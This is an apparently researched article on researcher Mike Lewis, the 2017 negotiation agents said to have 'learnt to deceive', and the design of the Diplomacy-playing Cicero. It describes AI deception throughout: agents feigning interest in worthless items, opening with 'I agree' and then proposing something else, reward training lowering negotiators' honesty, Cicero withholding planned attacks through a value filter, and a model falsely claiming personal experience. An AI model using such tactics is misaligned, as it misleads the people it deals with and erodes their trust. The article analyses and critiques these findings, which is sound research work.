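# Mike Lewis on negotiating agents, Cicero and deception in trained AI

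## Mike Lewis's career, research and public record on AI honesty

Mike Lewis is a researcher in natural language processing at Meta. He led the 2017 paper "Deal or No Deal?", in which software agents haggled in English over books, hats and balls. The paper reported that the agents had "learnt to deceive". In 2022 he was a corresponding author of the *Science* paper on Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy with people. Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate before every move and need allies to succeed. Cicero's makers called it largely honest, but critics disagree. Both systems now serve as examples in the debate over whether ordinary training can produce AI that deceives people.

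According to an undated Facebook AI staff page, Lewis took a master's degree at Oxford and then a doctorate at Edinburgh under Mark Steedman, on combining statistical and logical approaches to meaning. Several of his papers with Steedman were about parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence by computer. He then held a postdoctoral post with Luke Zettlemoyer at the University of Washington before joining Facebook's research lab, FAIR, in Seattle. Zettlemoyer remained a close collaborator. Lewis's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Mike Lewis*, lists dozens of papers they wrote together between 2015 and 2024.

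Lewis described himself as the pre-training lead for Llama 3, one of Meta's families of language models, in *Bridging the Gap Between Pre-training Data and Alignment*, the announcement of an invited talk at a 2024 workshop. There is less evidence of his position since then. LLMpeople's *Mike Lewis*, a community directory entry last reviewed on March 12, 2026, lists him at Meta AI with no title beyond "researcher".

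### Research on language models

Most of Lewis's work is about making language models (programs that learn to predict text) better or cheaper, and has little to do with deception. Author order roughly indicates his part in each project, since in this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually a senior supervisor.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict words across a large amount of text. Lewis was first author of BART (2019), a model that learns by restoring deliberately corrupted text. He was eighth of ten authors on RoBERTa (2019), which got much better results from Google's BERT model, largely by training it longer and on more data. Two other projects let a model look things up, so that it relies less on what it learned in pretraining. kNN-LM, with Lewis as last author, searches stored text for contexts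 like the current one and gives more weight to the words that followed them. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Lewis was eighth of its twelve authors; the first author, Patrick Lewis, is a different person.

A trained language model produces only probabilities for the next word, and a separate procedure uses them to generate text. A 2018 paper on story generation, with Lewis second of three authors, used top-k sampling, which picks at random among the k most likely words. Contrastive decoding, on which he was last author, compares a large model with a small one and favours text to which the large model gives a much higher probability, because small models are even more prone to repetition and incoherence. Context-aware decoding, on which he was third of six authors, makes a similar comparison within one model,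 run with and without a source document, to favour output that the document supports. The abstract on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Mike Lewis*, reports a 14.3% gain on a factuality measure when a LLaMA model summarised texts this way. Lewis was also fourth of nine authors on FActScore, which splits a generated biography into single facts and calculates the percentage that a reliable source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. This is the technical work closest to the subject of honesty, though a factual error alone does not show that a model is dishonest.

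Several of Lewis's papers aim to make language models more efficient to train and run. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained separate expert models on different kinds of text, such as legal or scientific writing, without having to synchronize the machines. Their combined model, built from 64 domains, did as well as a conventional one that used 2.5 times as much computing. Lewis was fourth of seven authors on that paper and last author of a successor, *BTS* (2025), which leaves the trained experts unchanged and trains small layers to connect them. LLM.int8(), where Lewis was second of four authors, stores and multiplies a model's numbers at lower precision so that the model fits on fewer chips. StreamingLLM, with Lewis last of five, keeps a model stable over very long inputs. The Byte Latent Transformer, with Lewis twelfth of fourteen, reads raw bytes instead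 of using a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, as most models do, and groups the bytes into longer chunks where the text is easy to predict.

### Two papers on alignment

In this literature, "alignment" mostly means training a text predictor to be an assistant that does what users want. In 2023, Lewis worked on two papers that reached somewhat different conclusions about how much of this training a model needs.

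*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), on which Lewis was thirteenth of fifteen authors, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. The team therefore trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit fiction forum, 50 from an existing collection of language tasks and 200 that the researchers wrote themselves. They made the prompts as varied as they could but kept the responses in the style of a helpful assistant. They used no human ratings or reward.

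Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models, one pair at a time, on 300 test prompts, and marked which was better or that neither was. LIMA's response was at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases. That is still a remarkable result for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%, which is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the ability.

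LIMA's safety results were weaker. Thirteen of its training examples showed a full or partial refusal, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA's answer began with a claim that the model had used Benadryl on dogs before, and recommended the drug.

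Later research has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. The LIMA-style model got many mathematics problems wrong, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its responses. This raises doubts about the original paper's main evidence, which was also a preference test, because a judge can prefer answers that sound expert but are wrong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that results like LIMA's prove only that shallow methods can achieve some alignment, and leave open how much of alignment is shallow. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a raw model and an aligned one lies in a small set of stylistic words, but argues from its own results that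 reasoning may go deeper. In February 2026 researchers were still trying to define the hypothesis precisely, as in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The hypothesis seems roughly right for tone and format but doubtful for reasoning.

One of the earliest qualifications came from a paper with Lewis's own name on it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, with Lewis as last author, looked for a way to get many more good examples without paying people to write them. The web is full of passages that would make good answers if only someone had asked the question, so the method works backwards from the answers:

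1. Train a base model on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the instruction from the answer. Run it over about 502,000 passages from the web, to produce for each one an instruction that the passage might be answering.
2. Train the same base model on the same pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate every new pair on a five-point scale. Keep only the best.
3. Train on the best pairs together with the original 3,200, then use the improved model to rate everything again and repeat. After the second rating about 42,000 pairs survived.

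With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting 65-billion-parameter model beat an OpenAI reference model in 83.7% of comparisons, while LIMA beat it in 62.7%. The filtering in the second step was essential, because training on unfiltered pairs brought no improvement however many the researchers added. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) later reused both the reverse labelling and the filter.

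Li and colleagues also measured how quickly quality grows with data. They fitted the formula w = α log N + C, where w is the percentage of comparisons won, N the number of training examples and C a constant. Under this formula, each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points, in proportion to α. They got an α of 6.95 for their own data and 2.86 for LIMA's, so doubling their own data added more than twice as many points. They called this a "contrasting observation" to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had found no gain from up to sixteen times as many examples, but they drew those from Stack Exchange alone, and they suspected that variety mattered more than quantity. A filtered sample of the whole web is highly varied, so the two findings are probably compatible.

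In the 2024 talk, Lewis presented backtranslation as one of two methods that could "reduce the need for a separate alignment phase of training". Here too, alignment means following instructions well. Neither paper tests whether a model is honest, although the false claim about the dogs shows how easily a model can pick up a human phrase that isn't true of it.

### Training methods and two senses of deception

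LIMA is a pure case of imitation learning, which trains a model to predict what people said or did in recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes choices and receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. To give the model enough practice, researchers often use self-play, in which it plays or talks with copies or versions of itself. In *Deal of No Deal?* (the misprint is in the original), a set of slides on the 2017 agents, Lewis explained that imitation alone had disappointed because the model "agrees too easily" and can't go beyond human strategies.

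Training by imitation and training by reward can both lead a model to make false statements. A model that imitates people will copy their lies. A model that learns from reward can learn to mislead even without examples of lies. If misleading messages happen to earn more points, training will make them more common unless something else prevents it.

Whether to call the result deception depends on the definition, and people in this dispute use two. In the behavioural sense, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than truth, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions of its own. In the intentional sense, a system deceives if it says something it believes is false, or hides a settled plan, in order to mislead.

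Suppose an online shop uses software that tests thousands of banners and keeps whichever sells the most shoes. The winning banner reads "only two pairs left". The warehouse is full, but the software has no access to the stock figures and nobody at the shop has checked. Customers regularly come away with a false belief and the shop profits from it, so this is deception in the behavioural sense, even though nobody has said anything they believed to be false. A shopkeeper who has just counted forty pairs and tells a customer there are two left also deceives in the intentional sense.

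The Benadryl answer was false, but it meets neither definition. LIMA's training had no reward that a misleading answer could increase. The most likely explanation is that people who give this sort of advice often start with their own experience.

The behavioural and intentional senses of deception require different evidence. The behavioural sense requires knowing only what a system said, what was true, what people came to believe and what the system gained by it. The intentional sense also requires some knowledge of the system's internal process, such as whether it had already selected a different move when it sent its message. So two people can agree on what a transcript says and still disagree about whether it contains deception.

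### What Lewis has said about honesty

Lewis has said little publicly about AI honesty. Apart from the two papers, his public record on it consists mainly of a company blog post, a few short press interviews in 2017 about the negotiation agents, and a thread and a video from 2022. The thread includes a brief statement about Cicero's honesty.

The slides list "bluffing" and "deceit" among the skills that negotiation requires, alongside planning and compromise. A slide about an agent that asked for something worthless to it is headed "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". "Deliberately" implies intent, but "apparently" qualifies that, so the heading is weak evidence that Lewis thought the agents meant to mislead anyone. It is better evidence that he was willing to use the word "deceptive" for his own system. His 2024 speaker biography says the media have covered his work "with varying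 levels of accuracy", but it doesn't name any story.

Statements by Lewis's colleagues can't fill the gaps in the record of his own views. Both papers had several authors, so a sentence in either commits the group without showing who wrote it or who would have put it differently. Meta's Cicero page has separate videos in which Lewis talks about the program's human-like dialogue and Noam Brown and Anton Bakhtin explain its strategic reasoning. The page also quotes Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, calling Cicero "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI", but nothing on the page attributes that judgement to Lewis.

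## The 2017 negotiation agents and the claim that they learnt to deceive

Both sides in a negotiation have a reason to hide what they want, and the final score shows how well hiding it worked. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) turned bargaining into a game simple enough for a small neural network to learn from examples.

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to divide it. Each player has a private value for each type of item. The whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player, and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They exchange messages in English until one marks that they have a deal, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

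### How the agents learned to bargain

The researchers first collected 5,808 dialogues between people playing the game, using workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 15 cents per dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. The workers reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The first stage of training was imitation. The network trained on every dialogue twice, once from each player's side, and learned to predict each word, including the partner's, from that player's values and the conversation so far. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

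The second stage was reinforcement learning. One copy of the imitation model stayed fixed and stood in for a human partner, while another copy bargained with it in 4,086 simulated conversations. Each update rewarded the learner for scoring above its running average. After every four such updates, the researchers added an imitation update to keep the messages close to human English.

The third stage, dialogue rollouts, involves no training at all. Before each turn the agent generates 10 candidate messages. For each one it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' lines itself, and then it sends the candidate with the highest expected reward:

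R(u) = E[ r(o) · p(o | x) ]

Here u is the candidate message, x is a complete conversation that continues from it, and o is the division the agent would enter at the end. r(o) is the number of points the agent would get from that division, p(o | x) is the probability the model assigns to it given the conversation, and E is the average over the simulations. The formula scores a message by the points it is likely to lead to, discounted for the chance that the two players enter different deals, and doesn't take into account whether the message is true. A 10-point ending with a probability of 0.6 counts as 6, so it scores lower than a 7-point ending that is certain.

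### Results against people

The researchers tested four versions on Mechanical Turk. The first two score columns count failed talks as zero.

| Version | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks ending in agreement | Agent's score in agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
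| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The full system was the only version to outscore its human partners. But it scored 4.6 points against them, slightly fewer than the imitation model's 4.7, because talks that ended without agreement offset its much better deals. Against the imitation model, it won 8.3 to 4.2 and reached agreement 94.4% of the time. It had trained against a partner that gave in easily, but people often preferred zero points to giving in to a partner that kept rephrasing one demand.

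The researchers had told the workers that they were bargaining with other humans, and few seemed to realize that they were not. The experiment did give people a false belief, but that belief came from the instructions and is not evidence of what the agents had learned.

### The case for "learnt to deceive"

The deception claim is about a narrower behaviour, feigned interest, in which an agent asks for an item it does not value so that it can give it up later as a concession. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" and print one in full. In that example, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 to the agent, and the other items were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

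The agent opened with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." The person refused, saying the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then asked for just the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person 6. As the researchers interpreted it, the agent's early interest in the books let it appear to compromise while giving up nothing.

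They argue that this was deceit and that the agents had learned it. Their reasoning is roughly that nobody designed the tactic, and that the people in the training data were "generally honest", so a model that only imitates them should give a deceptive message a low probability. But such a message may still earn a high reward, so an agent that picks messages by reward can find it. They add that deceit is a complex skill, which requires a hypothesis about the other party's beliefs and which children learn relatively late.

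Some of this is well supported. A player can only work out the other's values from the conversation, so asking for the books suggests that the player asking values them. Rollouts also give the phrase "so that it can later compromise" a literal basis. When the agent simulates what follows an opening bid, the simulation can include its own later concession and the partner's acceptance, and the bid's score then reflects both.

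### Problems with the claim

The printed dialogue is weak evidence of deception, though, because an agent that asks for nearly everything and then settles for what it needs would produce the same messages. The agent never claimed to value the books. The one literally false statement came from the person, who had 2 points to gain from the ball.

Lewis's slide on deceptive models seems to have a better example. Only one type of item, apparently the ball, had any value to the agent, at 10 points. The agent asked for "the book and 3 hats" and later proposed to take the ball and one hat. A greedy bidder has no reason to leave out the only item that earns it points, so the first request is harder to explain as an ordinary high opening bid. It could still be noise, since a small network sometimes asks for the wrong items.

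The paper doesn't give a rate for this behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it was a tactic or noise. "Numerous" could mean 1% of dialogues or 30%. The paper also doesn't compare the agents with the imitation model or the human players. If the imitation model asked for worthless items and then conceded them just as often, the agents would have learnt nothing new about deception from reward. The researchers could have made at least the human comparison with the data and code they released.

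The missing comparison matters more because of how rollouts work. The agent chooses among 10 messages produced by its own language model, with the sampling set to favour likely ones, so a very improbable misleading opening would rarely be among the candidates. For an agent with rollouts but no reinforcement learning, every candidate comes from a model of what people say. Facebook's own blog post on the research calls feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly", which fits badly with the suggestion that the agents had to go beyond honest human examples to find it.

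The system predicts its partner's next words, but it has no component that represents hypotheses about the partner's beliefs. Predicting words may be enough for deception in the behavioural sense, but it is far from showing an intention to mislead.

The same paper contains a stronger case, which the researchers classed as a language error. The full system sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed something different. They suggest that in the human data such openings usually come at the end of a conversation and are rarely followed by further bargaining, so the agent's simulations predict that the offer will be accepted. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, looked at this behaviour again in newer agents and found it only in models that used rollouts. This comparison, which is missing for feigned interest,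 suggests that planning for reward caused the behaviour. The tactic worked against other models but frustrated human partners, which suggests that many of them saw through it.

It is also unclear whether people believe what they hear in a negotiation. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a philosophical reply to the 2017 claim, argues that a false statement in bargaining is unethical only if it breaches trust that the speaker invited. A car dealer invites trust about the airbags but not about the lowest acceptable price, which buyers expect dealers to misstate. Feigning interest in a book is much more like misstating the price. The same reasoning weakens the claim that anyone was deceived, because a partner who discounts opening bids may never form the false belief. The reply adds that people may trust a chatbot more than a human dealer. The 2017 study could not test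 this because its workers thought their partners were human.

### What Lewis told the press

The paper's introduction puts "learnt to deceive" in italics. Facebook's blog post describes the same behaviour under the label "Intelligent maneuvers" and never uses the word "deceive". Both accounts give the same facts, including that nobody programmed the tactic, so they differ only in tone.

Lewis's quoted remarks in the press were closer to the blog. He came nearest to discussing deception in an email to Inverse, which Templeton quoted in *Facebook Let Its A.I. Negotiate, and the Lying Started Right Away*. "The models weren't trained to use any specific negotiating strategy," Lewis wrote. The ability to learn from experience and plan ahead had "enabled them to invent their own strategies". The word "lying" came from the headline, not from Lewis.

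In The Verge's *Chatbots are dumb, but wait until they learn how to negotiate*, Lewis compared rollouts to techniques for playing chess and Go; his co-author Dhruv Batra, not Lewis, said that no human had programmed the strategy. Reynolds (2017) reported in New Scientist's *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain* that Lewis thought bots with this skill would make useful assistants, for example to sort out calendar clashes. Lewis told Fortune that he would like one himself because booking meetings is "super annoying", and that he wanted it to accept a 7 a.m. slot only if it had to (Darrow, 2017, *A Bot to Schedule Your Meetings?*). None of these articles quotes him on the obvious question of whether such a bot should be allowed to bluff for its owner.

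### The invented-language story

A different part of the research, the agents' drift from English, became far more famous. Lewis's slides include samples such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with the last two words repeated many times over. In July 2017 news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm because it had invented its own language, but neither the alarm nor the shutdown was real.

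The researchers had already explained in the paper that when they updated both agents during reinforcement learning, the messages diverged from human language, so they held one agent fixed. This divergence, called language drift, happens because the agents are rewarded for good deals, not for keeping to English. Lewis called it "not important or particularly surprising". "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," he told Snopes. The team had stopped some experiments and changed the training because it wanted bots that could talk with people.

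The story about the agents' language resurfaced in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI bots, appeared to discuss private channels. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, asked Batra about the parallel. Batra said that people want to "ascribe intentionality and agency" to things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". That is a fair complaint about the language story, but it applies at least as well to the phrase "learnt to deceive" in a paper Batra co-wrote.

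In the 2017 agents, the same parameters governed what to say and how to say it, so a reward for better deals could also damage the English. Yarats and Lewis later separated the two. Their model first chooses one of 50 learned codes, each standing for a message's effect on the rest of the conversation, and then turns the code into words. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of code. In a test with 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, the new model with rollouts scored 7.45 against people and the older design 6.99, and people rated the new model's language slightly higher. Under reinforcement learning, the share of dialogues with an exactly repeated message fell from 12% to 1%.

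Separating the two keeps the sentences human, but words can also change meaning without changing form. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied this in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, using a game where an instructor sees a shape and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, who presses a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so a pair that swaps the two meanings can still earn the full reward. Suppose the instructor starts with probability a of sending the right message and the executor with probability b of following it literally. They proved that if a + b is less than 1, training ends with the meanings reversed, even when the executor starts out mostly literal. For example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the executor learns to do the opposite of what it reads.

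Their remedy is to have one executor serve several instructors with different tasks. In the simple game this removes the drift, provided that b starts above one half and the instructors start out alike. In a more complex strategy game it reduced the drift. Drift matters for deception because a message can mislead people about hats only if "hats" still means hats. Cicero's designers later dealt with a similar problem by keeping its play close to that of humans.

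### Newer tests of deception in bargaining

Recent studies have made the kind of before-and-after comparison that the 2017 paper lacked. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit, the worst price it would accept, and in some conditions only one side knew both limits. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4, with 2 for withholding information without lying. When better informed than the other side, five current models with no extra training averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to "misleading but technically true". Even so, the less informed side usually got the better price.

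The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the gains from trade. After training, judged honesty had fallen by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, and both got better prices. In one seller run, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

This supports the claim that training for reward can make a negotiator less honest much better than a printed dialogue does. But it still doesn't fully separate deceit from greed. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, its messages stayed bland and nearly unchanged while its price demands became extreme. The judge saw the whole transcript and both limits, so it may have marked down some hard bargaining as dishonesty.

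Lying also seems to help negotiators slightly. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language models and found that models that told one more lie per message than their partner tended to get a share of the deal about 3.2 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, and the typical gap between partners was only a little over half a lie per message.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured something closer to deception in the behavioural sense. They used a language model to estimate what the listener believed after each message, for example about a house for sale, and compared those beliefs with the facts. Models with seemingly harmless instructions were deceptive in about 26% of turns. Training with this measure as part of the reward reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other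 instruction-tuned models. The 2017 agents' reward did not include such a measure, and nobody checked what their partners believed.

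## The case that Cicero was built to be honest

The case for calling Cicero honest rests mostly on its design. Rewarding the 2017 agents for good deals could change what they said. Cicero's designers instead trained one part of the system to choose good moves and another to write messages as people do, and they tied the messages to the moves that Cicero planned.

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy controls a European power in 1901. A player who takes 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Before each round of moves, the players talk privately in pairs. No promise is binding, so players "can misrepresent their plans and double-deal", as Meta writes in a guide to the game. Everyone's orders then take effect simultaneously. An attack usually needs more support than the defence has, and a unit can support another player's unit, so players without allies rarely get far.

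### From plan to message

In the 2022 *Science* paper, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, illustrate the process with an exchange between England, played by Cicero, and France. England has proposed that both powers move into the English Channel, so that they block each other. France refuses, because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Cicero produces its reply in five steps:

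1. A model trained on human games predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations that Cicero has seen. The planning method, piKL, then shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit the player making them.
2. The planner picks the move for Cicero that does best against the predictions. Here, England's fleet in London goes to the North Sea.
3. That move becomes Cicero's half of the intent, the set of planned moves on which the message is based. The other half is a move for France. From the moves that France might plausibly make and a person might plausibly propose, the planner picks the one that is best for Cicero.
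4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages from the board, the conversation and the intent. The team had trained it on web text and then on about 12.9 million messages from human games. In the example it writes "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
5. Filters reject candidates that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero has a planner because a model that only imitates people is easy to mislead. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The imitation model first assigned a probability of about 94% to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model assigned 85% to Belgium. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement,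 so the model treated them as evidence of one.

piKL corrects for this by assuming that each player i wants a high score but also tends to act as people do. It looks for the policy π_i (a probability for each possible move) that maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score given everyone else's policies π_−i, τ_i is the imitation model's prediction, and D_KL measures how far the policy departs from that prediction. A large λ keeps the policy close to how humans play, while a small one lets it pursue a higher score. Russia's trick fails because sending the army to Belgium would be bad for England, so the move's probability falls back down. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used Cicero's estimates of expected score to help human players spot offers that are too good to be true.

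Cicero learned to estimate scores by playing against copies of itself. The copies moved pieces, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, but exchanged no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Leaving out messages avoided the language drift of the 2017 agents. It also meant that training could not reward any message, so Cicero had no opportunity to learn that a particular lie would improve its results. Any lies it could tell came from imitating people.

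### Three measures for honesty

To teach the language model to express an intent, the researchers had to label every human message with one. Using the obvious label, the move the player went on to make, would cause a serious problem because Diplomacy players lie so often. The model would learn to write friendly promises whenever it was given a plan to attack, because some players write "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attack.

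The researchers instead trained a separate model, using only dialogue they judged truthful, to label each message with the moves it implied. To select that dialogue, they calculated how likely the other player was to open the following turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The language model still trained on human lies, but each lie now tended to be labelled with the move the liar had promised. On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the labelling model found the right moves 97% of the time, against 93% without the truthfulness filter, an improvement of only about eight messages.

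The second measure, applied during play, was to base each message on the move Cicero planned at the time to make in the current turn. The designers could have given the language model a false plan, and it would probably have written a convincing lie. Using the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", Bakhtin and colleagues write, though it risked telling another player that Cicero was about to attack them.

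To test this, two expert players judged messages in 126 game situations. Both had co-written the paper, but they didn't know which version of the system had written which message. Before any filtering, 92.86% of Cicero's messages fitted its plan (9 failures), compared with 83.33% (21 failures) for a version that saw the board but had no intent. The experts had picked the situations because they were interesting, so the failure rate in ordinary play could be quite different.

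The third measure was a filter for messages that contradicted the intent. It compared the predicted probability of Cicero's planned move before and after adding the candidate message to the conversation. If Cicero planned to attack Belgium and the candidate promised to leave Belgium alone, the probability of the attack would fall and the filter would reject the message. The team calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages from games with an early version of Cicero. It caught 13 of the 20 messages that contradicted the intent (65% recall), but also rejected 24% of the others, or roughly 240 harmless messages.

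If those rates held in the later league games, where Cicero sent about 132 messages per game, roughly one message per game contradicted its current plan. That isn't many for a game in which dishonesty is common. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation agents at the University of Southern California, was less impressed. In *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news article reprinted by his institute, USC ICT, he noted that experts had rated about 10% of messages as inconsistent with the plan or the board. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," he said. Those messages were rated before filtering, so the figure overstates how many inconsistent messages players saw. The ratings are also mostly evidence of random mistakes, which can mislead someone without being a means to an end.

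A more important limitation is that these tests don't measure how often Cicero later made the move it had promised. They only compare a message with the plan Cicero had when it wrote the message.

### What the team said

The *Science* paper says that the researchers controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Lewis made a stronger claim on Twitter in November 2022, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him more fully and includes his reason, that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, likewise wrote in December that Cicero may change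 its mind but "does not intentionally lie".

The design largely supports Lewis's claim about messages, apart from the errors that got through. His phrase "never intentionally backstab" goes further. If a player sincerely promises support, then sees a better opportunity and attacks, most players would call that a backstab, and the attack is intentional. Lewis concedes most of this in his second sentence.

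But some changes of mind are innocent. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero withdraws its fleet as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first, at Edinburgh. Dropping an offer that the other side has refused is not deception in either sense. *We need to talk about Cicero* recounts that critics later cited transcripts of cases they considered much less innocent.

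Two of Lewis's colleagues gave different reasons for the team's preference for honesty. Adam Lerer wrote that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", so it did not use deception effectively and the team abandoned it. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, thought honesty was better play and wrote that Cicero "gets clearly better results when it is honest". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes both. Goff also told Vice that the best human players learn that lies are a poor strategy and that "Cicero learnt that too".

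Lerer's explanation fits the published design better. Cicero's planner considered how a message would affect moves in the current turn, but not how a lie might damage a relationship later. An agent that can't estimate this damage is better off not lying, but that is no reason to expect honesty from an agent that can. Cicero can hardly have learned from self-play that lying is a poor strategy, since its copies exchanged no messages. The team seems more likely to have learned this by comparing versions of Cicero.

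The paper doesn't report a comparison with a version designed to lie. The closest test was a set of simulated games using a version of Cicero without intents or filters. Against six copies of the standard Cicero, this version scored 14.5%, close to an equal share of 14.3%. Against six agents that only imitated people, it scored 35.5%, compared with 32.0% for the standard version. Brown and colleagues attributed the higher score to the fact that it could send more messages, since the imitation agents responded to friendly messages almost regardless of content. They concluded that such simulations are an unreliable test of dialogue. Goff's view is plausible and comes from an expert, but these results don't confirm it.

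Lerer's word "abandoned" suggests that the team had tried deception. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* reports that early versions were outright deceptive and that the researchers added filters to make Cicero lie less. Noam Brown, another of the paper's corresponding authors, gives the team's most candid and probably most accurate account in that article, saying that they were filtering out "the most extreme forms of deception" but that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

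### What the design left open

Cicero recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. Nothing required it to tell a partner that the plan had changed. The league's five-minute turns made this worse. To keep up, the team ran each conversation on a separate machine. A reply took 10 to 30 seconds to write, and only a message from the player in that conversation interrupted it. So Cicero could be promising France a move while a message from Germany was already changing the plan.

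Cicero's promises about later turns were even less tied to its own plans. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the rest of the intent. This model had learned from the labelled messages, so it predicted the moves a person would be likely to talk about, which may not be the moves Cicero would make. In a test game, Italy told Cicero, playing Austria, that it would need help in 1902. "Of course, happy to do that!" Cicero replied. It had not worked out whether helping Italy in 1902 would be a good idea. It is hard to call this a lie, because Cicero had no contrary plan to hide, but Italy could easily have taken the reply for a commitment.

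Another filter ranked messages by strategic value, which it estimated as Cicero's expected score if Cicero made its planned move and the recipient reacted to the message as piKL predicted. When eight candidates differed enough in value, which the team expected about 15% of the time, the filter removed the worst three. If Cicero planned to attack Holland, a message that mentioned the attack would score badly because it would lead Germany to defend Holland. A friendly remark about Denmark would score better. Like the rollout formula in the 2017 agents, this score does not measure whether a message is true.

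The intent filter could still block a false promise to leave Holland alone, but it couldn't make Cicero mention the attack. Hiding a settled plan to mislead someone is deception in the intentional sense, so the value filter is the hardest part of the design to reconcile with "largely honest". The best defence is that few Diplomacy players expect a warning of an attack. Goff also told Vice that Cicero would usually answer honestly if asked a specific question about its plans.

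The honesty measures also covered only moves. A message can give a reason, report what another player said or explain an absence, and the system didn't check such statements against a record of the facts. The nonsense classifiers caught some false claims about the board. The researchers also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", because the language model tended to invent details about its personal life and the website.

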